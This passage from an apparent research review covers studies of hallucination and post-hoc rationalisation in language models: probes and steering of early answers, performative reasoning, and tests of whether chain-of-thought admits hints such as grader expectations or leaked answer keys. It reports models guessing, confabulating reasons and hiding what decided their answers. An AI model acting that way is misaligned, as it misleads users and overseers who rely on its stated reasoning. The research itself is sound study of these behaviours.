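*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore prefer o4-mini.

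The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still guessed too often. When the penalty for an error was equivalent to three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also argues that some guessing starts earlier, when a model learns from ordinary text. A birthday that appears only once in that text follows no pattern that would help the model recall it or recognise a false one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a model trained only on that text will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true.

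The argument that scoring keeps models guessing is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Kalai and colleagues didn't train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The argument also doesn't explain why a model defends a guess after making it. It does suggest why nothing discourages the defence, since a test that marks only the final answer doesn't penalise a false reason.

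### Training on reasons written backwards

Developers often have questions with good answers but no record of the reasoning that led to them. They can show a model both the question and the answer, have it write the steps in between, and then train a second model on the result, with the steps placed before the answer. In the notation above, the steps come from p(*r* | *q*, *a*), but the second model has to learn p(*r* | *q*), which means writing the steps without being given the answer.

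Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the visible answer shapes such reasoning. They took a finished piece of reasoning and calculated the model's entropy at several points, with and without the answer in the context:

influence of the answer = average of [*H*(next token | *q*, *r* so far) − *H*(next token | *q*, *a*, *r* so far)]

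*H* is entropy. A high score means seeing the answer makes the reasoning much easier to predict. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B, multiplied by 100.

| How the model wrote the reasoning | Influence of the answer |
|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 2.3 |
| Seeing the answer, no special instruction | 31.5 |
| Seeing the answer, told not to reveal it until the end | 34.7 |
| Seeing the answer, told the same more forcefully | 34.7 |
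| Seeing the answer, with an abstract outline written first | 22.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made its reasoning slightly less likely to contain the answer's distinctive words, but raised the answer's influence by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues compare this with people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop thinking of one. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The scores fit that idea, but they measure only how predictable the text is, not what the model keeps track of.

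The increase is also fragile. In the larger Qwen3-8B, it was only about 2% on a rescaled version of the score. An earlier measure seemed to show the same effect, but the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers recalibrated the measure, and they replaced it. The safer conclusion is that telling a model to hide the answer doesn't remove the answer's influence. The outline worked better. It listed the type of each step, such as planning or checking, but not its result.

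Peng and colleagues also trained models on reasoning written with the answer in view. After this training, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Most of that fall may be unrelated to the visible answer, because the training questions came from general chatbot use and, as the researchers acknowledge, lacked competition-level mathematics.

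A smaller experiment compares the two kinds of reasoning more directly. On a benchmark of chat requests, a model trained on reasoning written without seeing the answer scored 45.2, against 44.0 for one trained on reasoning written after seeing the answer. When a different model produced the reasoning, the gap was 2.4 points. So seeing the answer seems to make the reasoning worse as training material, but by much less than the AIME result suggests. The study doesn't show how much of this material goes into commercial chatbots.

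### Do larger models defend their mistakes more?

Three studies from 2026 compare models of different sizes, and their main results seem to conflict. Yeom and colleagues concluded that larger models more often go wrong "despite knowing the answer". Chakrabarti found that errors cluster more in larger models. PHRBench found that larger models correct false statements more often.

Yeom and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen and Llama families, nine instruction-tuned and nine base, with between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each short factual question, they added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin the right answer. In one example, where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the tokens that could begin one of its names had a combined probability of about 0.5, but the most likely one, "Saint", had only 0.24.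 The model wrote "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because that token had a higher probability, 0.31.

In some wrong answers from tuned models, the right answer's first tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.2. The share of such cases among wrong answers rose from 16% in the smallest models to 47% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In about four fifths of these cases, the model's first token matched the right one, so they are weak evidence that the model knew the answer. For example, a model that writes "Adam Levine" where the answer is Adam Smith gets "Adam" right, but many people are called Adam. If we count only the cases where the first token was wrong, the share ranges from 2.9% to 10.2%. Even in those cases, a probability of 0.2 is what we would expect from a model that is unsure, so "knowing" is too strong a word.

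In those stricter cases, the average probability of the wrong token the models chose rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models. It stayed near 0.3 in the base models. Larger size therefore seems to make models commit more firmly to a wrong answer only when combined with instruction tuning. The Llama comparison is cleaner because the largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the others.

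Chakrabarti's measure of this clustering rises from 1.08 to 1.71 as model size increases, even though false claims become rarer. A second measure in the same paper follows a similar pattern. On one set of questions, about 63% of the claims at the start of an answer were false in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 11% in the largest. Over the course of the answer, the error rate grew relative to its starting value by about 14% in the small model and about 153% in the large one, which implies final error rates of roughly 72% and 28%. The large model's error rate rises faster, but its claims at the end of an answer are still more reliable than the small model's claims at the start.

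The steady rise in the ratio also depends partly on how the program picks tokens. When Chakrabarti reran a small set of questions with the program always picking the most probable token, the ratio rose from 1.43 in the smallest of the five models to a peak of 2.14 in a middle-sized one, then fell to 1.79 in the largest.

One question in *PHRBench* asks which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point, with an added false remark that branched molecules attract each other more strongly. *PHRBench* sorts responses by whether the model accepted the false statement, worked around it or explicitly corrected it. The table gives the smallest and largest model in each of three families, followed by three commercial models. The last column is calculated from the two accuracy columns.

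| Model | Corrected the false statement | Accuracy with a true statement added | Accuracy with a false statement added | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.6% | 24.6% | 20.6% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 26.5% | 52.2% | 44.2% | 15% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 25.6% | 46.0% | 43.8% | 5% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 39.1% | 58.2% | 47.4% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.9% | 34.2% | 31.9% | 7% |
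| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 19.2% | 48.4% | 40.9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.3% | 57.5% | 48.4% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 58.5% | 46.4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 61.6% | 44.7% | 27% |

In all three families, larger models corrected the false statement more often but also lost more percentage points of accuracy. Part of the larger loss is due to their starting with more right answers. That doesn't explain all of it, because the relative fall in accuracy also grew with size in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, though it hardly changed in Qwen2.5.

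The three studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Yeom and colleagues looked at the model's choice of first token, before it had written anything to defend. Chakrabarti looked at what models write after their own false claims, and the PHRBench researchers looked at how models respond to false claims from elsewhere. A larger model can correct more of the false statements it reads and make fewer mistakes of its own, yet still be more likely to follow one mistake with another. None of the studies repeated Zhang and colleagues' new-session test across model sizes, so it is still unknown whether larger models defend their own wrong answers more often.

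There is even less evidence about frontier models. Yeom and colleagues couldn't test closed models because their method needs the probabilities of the first token. Chakrabarti's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and all the models ran with their thinking mode off. PHRBench includes commercial models, but newer ones have since replaced them. GPT-5.2 had the lowest correction rate of the three in the table and the largest fall in accuracy. But its responses averaged only 45 tokens, compared with 415 for the largest Qwen3 model. A response that short may give the answer without mentioning that the added statement was false.

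## Has the model decided before it writes any reasoning?

A model that writes a chain of thought gives its reasons before its answer, but it may have settled on the answer before writing the first step. Suppose the hedge reply had begun with the user's clay soil, compared hornbeam with yew, and then recommended hornbeam. If the model had already settled on hornbeam when it began, the comparison would be post-hoc rationalisation, just as it would be if the reply had named hornbeam first.

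To find out, researchers can look for signs of an early choice inside the model, or interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer at once.

### Reading an answer from the activations

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. To build one, researchers record the activations for many questions, label each record with the answer the model eventually gave, and look for a pattern that separates the labels. They then test the probe on new questions.

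Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe. Their prompts ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at that colon, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for all the questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

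*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

Here *μ* is the average. If the activations were two numbers long, and averaged (5, 2) before a "yes" and (1, 2) before a "no", then *w* would be (4, 0), because only the first number's average differs between the two answers. Real activations contain thousands of numbers.

For a new question with activations *x*, the probe's score is the cosine similarity of *x* and *w*, which measures how closely their directions match. A high score predicts "yes".

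Cox and colleagues use the AUC ("area under the curve") to report how well the probe's scores separate the model's "yes" answers from its "no" answers. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model answers with "yes" than to a randomly chosen one that it answers with "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that the probe ranks every such pair correctly.

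An answer is pre-committed if researchers can read it from a model's internal state before the model writes any reasoning. A high AUC shows that the activations predict the answer, but it doesn't establish the firm decision that the name suggests.

### Four kinds of yes-or-no question

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each of four tasks, they used 500 questions to build the probe and 500 to test it. The table gives the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned before answering, calculated from the paper's results, and the range of AUCs across the five models.

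| Task | Example | Change in accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Could a soldier at Iwo Jima have used an iPhone? | +1.2 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Social behaviour | Is it appropriate to keep things clean? | −0.2 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Logical deduction | Given two clues, is the black book leftmost? | +9.7 points | 0.69 to 0.88 |

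On anachronisms and social behaviour, the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, and reasoning hardly changed the average accuracy. The probes did much worse on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues take this to mean that the models work out their answers to the deduction questions while they write.

That is probably right, but the pattern has exceptions. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes still did well. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, about 24 points, yet its early answers were the easiest for the probes to read. A model can apparently lean towards an answer from the start and still benefit from reasoning.

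### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A probe might pick up something that accompanies the answer without affecting it. Steering tests for this by adding a chosen vector to the activations and seeing how the output changes. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w*:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *w*

A positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative *α* towards "no". The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer by adding the vector at every token it wrote. For comparison, they also steered with random vectors of the same length, at right angles to *w*.

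The random vectors also changed many answers, approaching half at high strengths, as we would expect if the model lost track of the question and guessed. But *w* changed more answers than they did in every model and task, and the gap was clearest in the largest model of each family.

GPT-5-mini then judged the reasoning behind the wrong answers. It checked whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them, which gives four possible results.

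| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning (shouldn't occur, since the answer is wrong) | Non-entailment |
| **At least one premise false** | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In the paper's main example of confabulation, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true premise and correctly answered no. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

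In an example of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B read that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then had to decide whether they were. Under steering, it wrote "We know limes are the cheapest" but answered that the statement was implausible.

The Messi response is more orderly than most. To check the judge's consistency, Cox and colleagues had it grade 200 randomly chosen responses a second time. In the first grading, 108 were hallucination, 47 confabulation, 40 non-entailment and five sound reasoning. More than half therefore combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. The sample includes strongly steered responses, which were more often incoherent, and the two gradings agreed on only 81.5% of the labels. (The paper's "confabulation" is also a narrow category. The false premises in the hallucination group are confabulated reasons too, even though the conclusion doesn't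 follow from them.)

Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they were still steering the model when it wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no". That could explain the limes example, where the reasoning was correct until the last line. It can't fully explain the Messi example, because the false premise came before the answer.

But they were also steering the model while it wrote that premise. The Messi example therefore shows that steering the model towards "yes" can make it invent a supporting fact, but not that an answer the model has already settled on has the same effect without steering. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer. Steering only at the colon would be a further test, since any effect on the answer would then have to pass through the rest of the response.

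They also found that *w* makes words such as "impossible" more likely for the anachronism questions, and words such as "inappropriate" and "unacceptable" more likely for social behaviour. The probe therefore seems to detect a general judgement about the sentence, from which the answer follows, rather than a choice between options A and B.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

The models in that study write short explanations when asked. Reasoning models are trained further to work through a problem at length before they reply, so we might expect them to decide later. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The questions came from two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

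Before either model had written any reasoning, the best probes predicted its decision with an AUC above 0.90 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and benchmark. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1.0 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

An early decision can still be based on the relevant evidence. The prompt lists the available tools, and many of the questions depend on whether any of them suits the request, so a model can determine immediately that none does.

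Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models with a difference between mean activations taken before the reasoning. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting, out of 100 questions in each case.

| Model and benchmark | Changed from tool call to no call | Changed from no call to tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
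| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, where the activations were of similar size. This changed no decisions, so it is unlikely that just any large disturbance would have changed them.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The probe gave a 16% probability of a tool call. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering towards a tool call, its reasoning began in much the same way and mentioned that the tool was for volume. The model then suggested that the volume tool might be the way to play the song, and turned the volume up to 100.

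Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as judges and classified how the reasoning had changed. Across both tested models and both benchmarks, the judges agreed on the category in 161 cases where steering produced a tool call. In 108 of these, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. Where steering prevented a tool call, they found this in only four of 88 cases.

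The difference probably arises because a tool call needs specific values. A model pushed into making a call without enough information has to invent them, and the judges counted an invented value as a confabulated reason. To avoid a call, the model only has to raise doubts. In one case, it had been about to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton. Under steering, it questioned at length whether the tool also needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more information.

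These experiments share the weakness of the Messi example, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote. The evidence from reasoning models is also mixed. Cox and colleagues found that steering GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had almost no effect, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. But steering may have failed because their method didn't suit this model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because that design calls for a different technique.

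### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, ICML, 2026) tracked answers through the whole chain of thought in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways. First, they used a probe to read the model's activations. Second, they used forced answering, which cuts off the reasoning and makes the model choose an option at once. Third, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the reasoning model had settled on.

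If the probe can predict the answer long before Gemini can find it in the text, the model is writing as though the question were still open. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measure it by comparing how the accuracy of the probe and of Gemini changes as the reasoning proceeds. A difference near zero means the two improve together.

For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The second value is low because, on these harder questions, the answer became readable inside the model at about the same rate as it appeared in the text. The values for GPT-OSS 120B were closer together, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so that model may have done some performative reasoning on hard questions too.

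One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option more than 90% probability before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's prediction stayed the same throughout.

A question about Python went differently. The probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. Once the reasoning accounted for the question being about Python 3, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer, so the reasoning changed an early answer that had looked almost certain.

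DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also contained more reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisations when the probe was less confident. These moments made up 4.5% of steps in such responses, compared with 2.0% in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief is too strong for a difference of about two to one. They also did not reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

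Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. Results varied widely between tasks. The figures below ignore changes that lasted only a few sentences.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Questions where the answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
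|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 57% |
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 43% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 45% |
| Giving a numerical answer | 23.5% | 52% |

The model almost always kept its first choice of tool, which fits the early tool decisions that Esakkiraja and colleagues found. On mathematical problems, it usually replaced its first answer. The title "Decide Early and Explain Later" therefore describes tool choice much better than it describes mathematics.

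Forced answering can also make an early choice look firmer than it was, because it records the model's preferred option however slight the preference. With four options, even a random first guess would match the final answer a quarter of the time.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only responses where reasoning had clearly helped, excluding questions the model could already answer correctly without it. In these responses, the model often became confident of one answer, then switched to another. It usually settled on its final answer abruptly, after a single sentence, and then kept it. Gemma 4 reached this point 13% to 23% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS 20B reached it 43% to 68% of the way through.

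To test whether the later text mattered, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before this point, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. The later text still had some influence, since the model gave a different answer in 28% of runs when they changed half of the numbers there.

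### Forecasts and the news behind them

Choosing a hedge is more like forecasting than taking a multiple-choice exam, because the model has to weigh incomplete evidence without a list of options. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models trained to predict events from news articles in the prompt.

When the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, had to answer the test questions without any reasoning, 67% of its answers matched the one it most often reached with reasoning. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

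Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version reflected the articles that had influenced its forecast. They removed one article at a time and ran the model again. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with the same articles, so a user comparing the two explanations would have had little sign that the article mattered.

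Some of the 107 cases may be due to chance, because each probability was averaged over only three responses, and responses to the same prompt vary. The researchers also measured the change in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a small edit that changes the meaning.

A probe trained to predict whether a forecast would prove correct offers some evidence that the effect is real. Its output shifted in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases. But the probe read activations from the model's own responses, so it could have picked up the same chance variation.

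The model was much more likely to mention evidence that the researchers added. When they inserted a misleading article, the model usually followed and cited it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 of 489 questions.

### Is an early answer only a leaning, or harmless?

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may be detecting something else, such as the name the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They recorded the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in responses that eventually reached the right answer. One probe predicted which candidate the model would name next with 96.6% accuracy. Another predicted the final answer from the same activations with 22.1% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

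Han and colleagues found the opposite when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. The final answer was much easier to decode with a probe than the next option to be mentioned, and they could decode it even before the reasoning had referred to any option. The two experiments used different models, questions and types of probe, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

This objection is weaker against the probes that read the activations before any reasoning, because at that point the model is about to write something like "The user is asking", not the name of an answer. Those probes do seem to pick up information about the eventual answer, but they don't show how firmly that answer is fixed.

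Cox and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning in 50 correct responses from each model on each task. When they replaced it with "...", at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning. In one of the two exceptions, Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sports, although the probe had predicted its answers on that task with an AUC of 0.96. Evidently, a probe can predict an answer before the reasoning is written even when the answer depends on that reasoning.

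Cox and colleagues also had GPT-5 edit the reasoning so that it pointed to the opposite answer. The early answers were easiest to read on anachronisms and social behaviour, but the edits changed 52% to 78% of the answers on anachronisms and only 10% to 38% on social behaviour. A high AUC is therefore a poor guide to how easily later text can overturn an answer. They describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model can still change them.

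Even if reasoning could change a model's initial leaning toward an answer, that leaning may survive because the model writes the reasoning itself. When Eternis-Forecaster's immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and ended at the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

If the early answer is right, settling on it does little harm to accuracy. Cox and colleagues point out that working everything out again would waste effort. By stopping early, Boppana and colleagues could cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU by 68% while keeping 97% of its accuracy. But settling early is a problem for readers who use the written reasoning to check the answer. The three passes through the options for "New World Order" look like careful checking, but they had no visible effect on the model's choice.

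Longer reasoning may not help if the early answer is wrong because the model lacks a fact. Sarfati and colleagues sorted the forecasting questions by how widely the 32-billion-parameter model's immediate answers were spread across candidates. In the third with the widest spread, reasoning raised accuracy only from 9% to 13%, and the articles in the prompt contained the right answer 5% of the time. The smaller model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. Part of that gap may arise because widely reported events are easier to predict. Sarfati and colleagues suggest searching for more articles before the model reasons when the spread is wide, but they haven't tested this.

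## Does asking for reasoning first solve the problem?

If a model tends to generate support for what it has already written, the simplest remedy is to ask for the reasoning before the answer. This removed most of GPT-4's wrong answers in the snowballing study. But many of that study's questions required several steps of reasoning, whereas many requests for advice depend more on facts and judgement.

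### Changing only the order

*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) started from a mistake many chatbots made at the time, saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Xie gave four models multiple-choice questions and told them either to choose an option in the first sentence and then explain it, or to reason first and then choose. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, all long superseded.

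Asking for reasoning first did not reliably improve scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, three of the four models scored 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points higher when they answered first. On MMLU, whose 57 subjects include mathematics and law, reasoning first raised the scores of Claude, Gemini and Llama by 2.2 to 5.7 points.

Many answers changed even though these differences are small. Depending on the model and question set, the two instructions led to the same answer on only 66% to 90% of questions. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The rest consists of gains and losses that largely cancel out.

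Two examples from Claude show that reasoning first can help or hurt. When Claude answered first, it wrote that Nigeria had never won a Nobel Prize, then mentioned Wole Soyinka's 1986 prize for literature and explained it away as an award to an individual. When it reasoned first, it recalled Soyinka and answered correctly. Another question asked when to watch out for vampires. Claude chose the option that vampires aren't real when it answered first, but chose "at night" after reasoning about vampire folklore.

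Xie suggests asking once for the answer first and once for the reasoning first, then showing the model both replies and asking for a final answer. When the two replies disagreed, the final answer was right more often than replies to the better of the two instructions in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. It was still right only 39% to 62% of the time, so disagreement is a useful warning that the model is unreliable on that question. Agreement does not guarantee that the replies are right. When both gave the same wrong answer, the model almost always kept it, because comparing them added no new information.

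### Pictures and fact-checking

Two studies from 2026 found cases where reasoning first did harm. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 10,000 pictures from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. For each picture, models separately judged one true statement and two plausible but false ones. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, one false statement called it a ceremonial sword and the other called it a hunting knife.

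For the pictures where a model had accepted the true statement, the researchers counted how often it also accepted a false one. In Modern Standard Arabic, for example, Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of the true statements, but it also accepted a false statement for 30% of those pictures. Models generally made this mistake more often when they reasoned first, and less often when they answered first and then gave their evidence. The effect was strongest in Arabic and its dialects.

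The models judged each statement on its own, so they weren't reversing earlier answers here. Reasoning may have made them more likely to accept any plausible statement. A model that begins by discussing ceremonial swords can probably find a detail in the picture that fits.

The other study used a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank based on the text already in place on either side, and the program keeps the predictions with the highest confidence scores. The last word on the page can therefore be one of the first the model fills in.

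In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had the diffusion model LLaDA-8B and two ordinary models check 500 real-world claims using evidence supplied in the prompt. Each model had to give a verdict and a short justification.

| Model | Accuracy with verdict first | Accuracy with justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode on | 89.5% | 88.0% |
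| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

Asking for the justification first did not hurt LLaDA's performance, but LLaDA settled on its verdict within the first few steps whichever order the prompt requested. The request therefore changed the layout of the answer more than the order in which LLaDA produced it. Devasier then blocked the verdict until LLaDA had filled in a set share of the justification. Accuracy stayed at 86.6% when a quarter had to be filled in first, but fell to 79.2% at half and 71.9% at nine tenths. LLaDA's early predictions often favoured the right verdict, then shifted away from it as mistakes accumulated in the justification.

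In another test, Devasier inserted the wrong verdict and had LLaDA write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification supported the right verdict instead. In 37% it reached the wrong verdict through faulty logic, and in 13% it invented facts. One claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. Forced to reject it, LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and that she was confirmed on September 26. The evidence in the prompt contained no dates.

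This is better evidence than the steering experiments that an answer can produce confabulated reasons, because the wrong verdict was part of the text and nobody altered LLaDA's activations while it wrote. These reasons could also mislead the model. When Devasier removed the verdicts and had LLaDA choose again from the justifications it had written, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it used justifications written by people.

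The harm from delaying the verdict may be specific to this task. LLaDA had only about 48 tokens for its justification, and the evidence was already in the prompt, so there was little to work out. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion models on mathematics, with 280 tokens for reasoning and one for the answer, a letter from A to D. Holding back the answer until about halfway through raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy to 90.0%, from 87.5% when they held back a reasoning token for the same time. Dream-7B's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 69.7%. Waiting probably helped because the answer depends on intermediate results from the arithmetic. Similarly, *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that post-hoc reasoning is less common on step-by-step mathematics.

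Telling a diffusion model to reason may not change the order in which it works, or may make it settle on an answer earlier. On 1,069 school mathematics problems, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of responses in which the model settled on the answer before half of the reasoning was written from 15.9% to 24.5%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 76.9% to 74.3%.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

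Most chatbots write from left to right, so asking for reasoning first puts the reasoning in the context before the answer. But the reasoning can still leave out what decided the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, the correct option was in the same position in every example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning supported whichever option they had picked and never mentioned its position.

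Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint and looked only at responses where the hint had changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these responses and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young extended the experiment to 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases with a written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. As a check, Young also searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

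| What the hint said | Cases | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
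| Someone gained unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results for the professor hint depend heavily on whether mentioning the hint counts as admitting its influence. Nearly all of the reasoning mentioned the professor or something similar, but in much of it Claude found no admission that the professor's opinion had decided the answer. A model can write "the professor says B, but let me check", then give a faulty argument for B.

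By Claude's judgement, the average rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference between models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The two percentages are therefore poor evidence that reasoning models have become more open about their reasons.

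A user who reads only the final reply is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the replies that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but a short reply might leave out the hint simply because it leaves out most of the reasoning.

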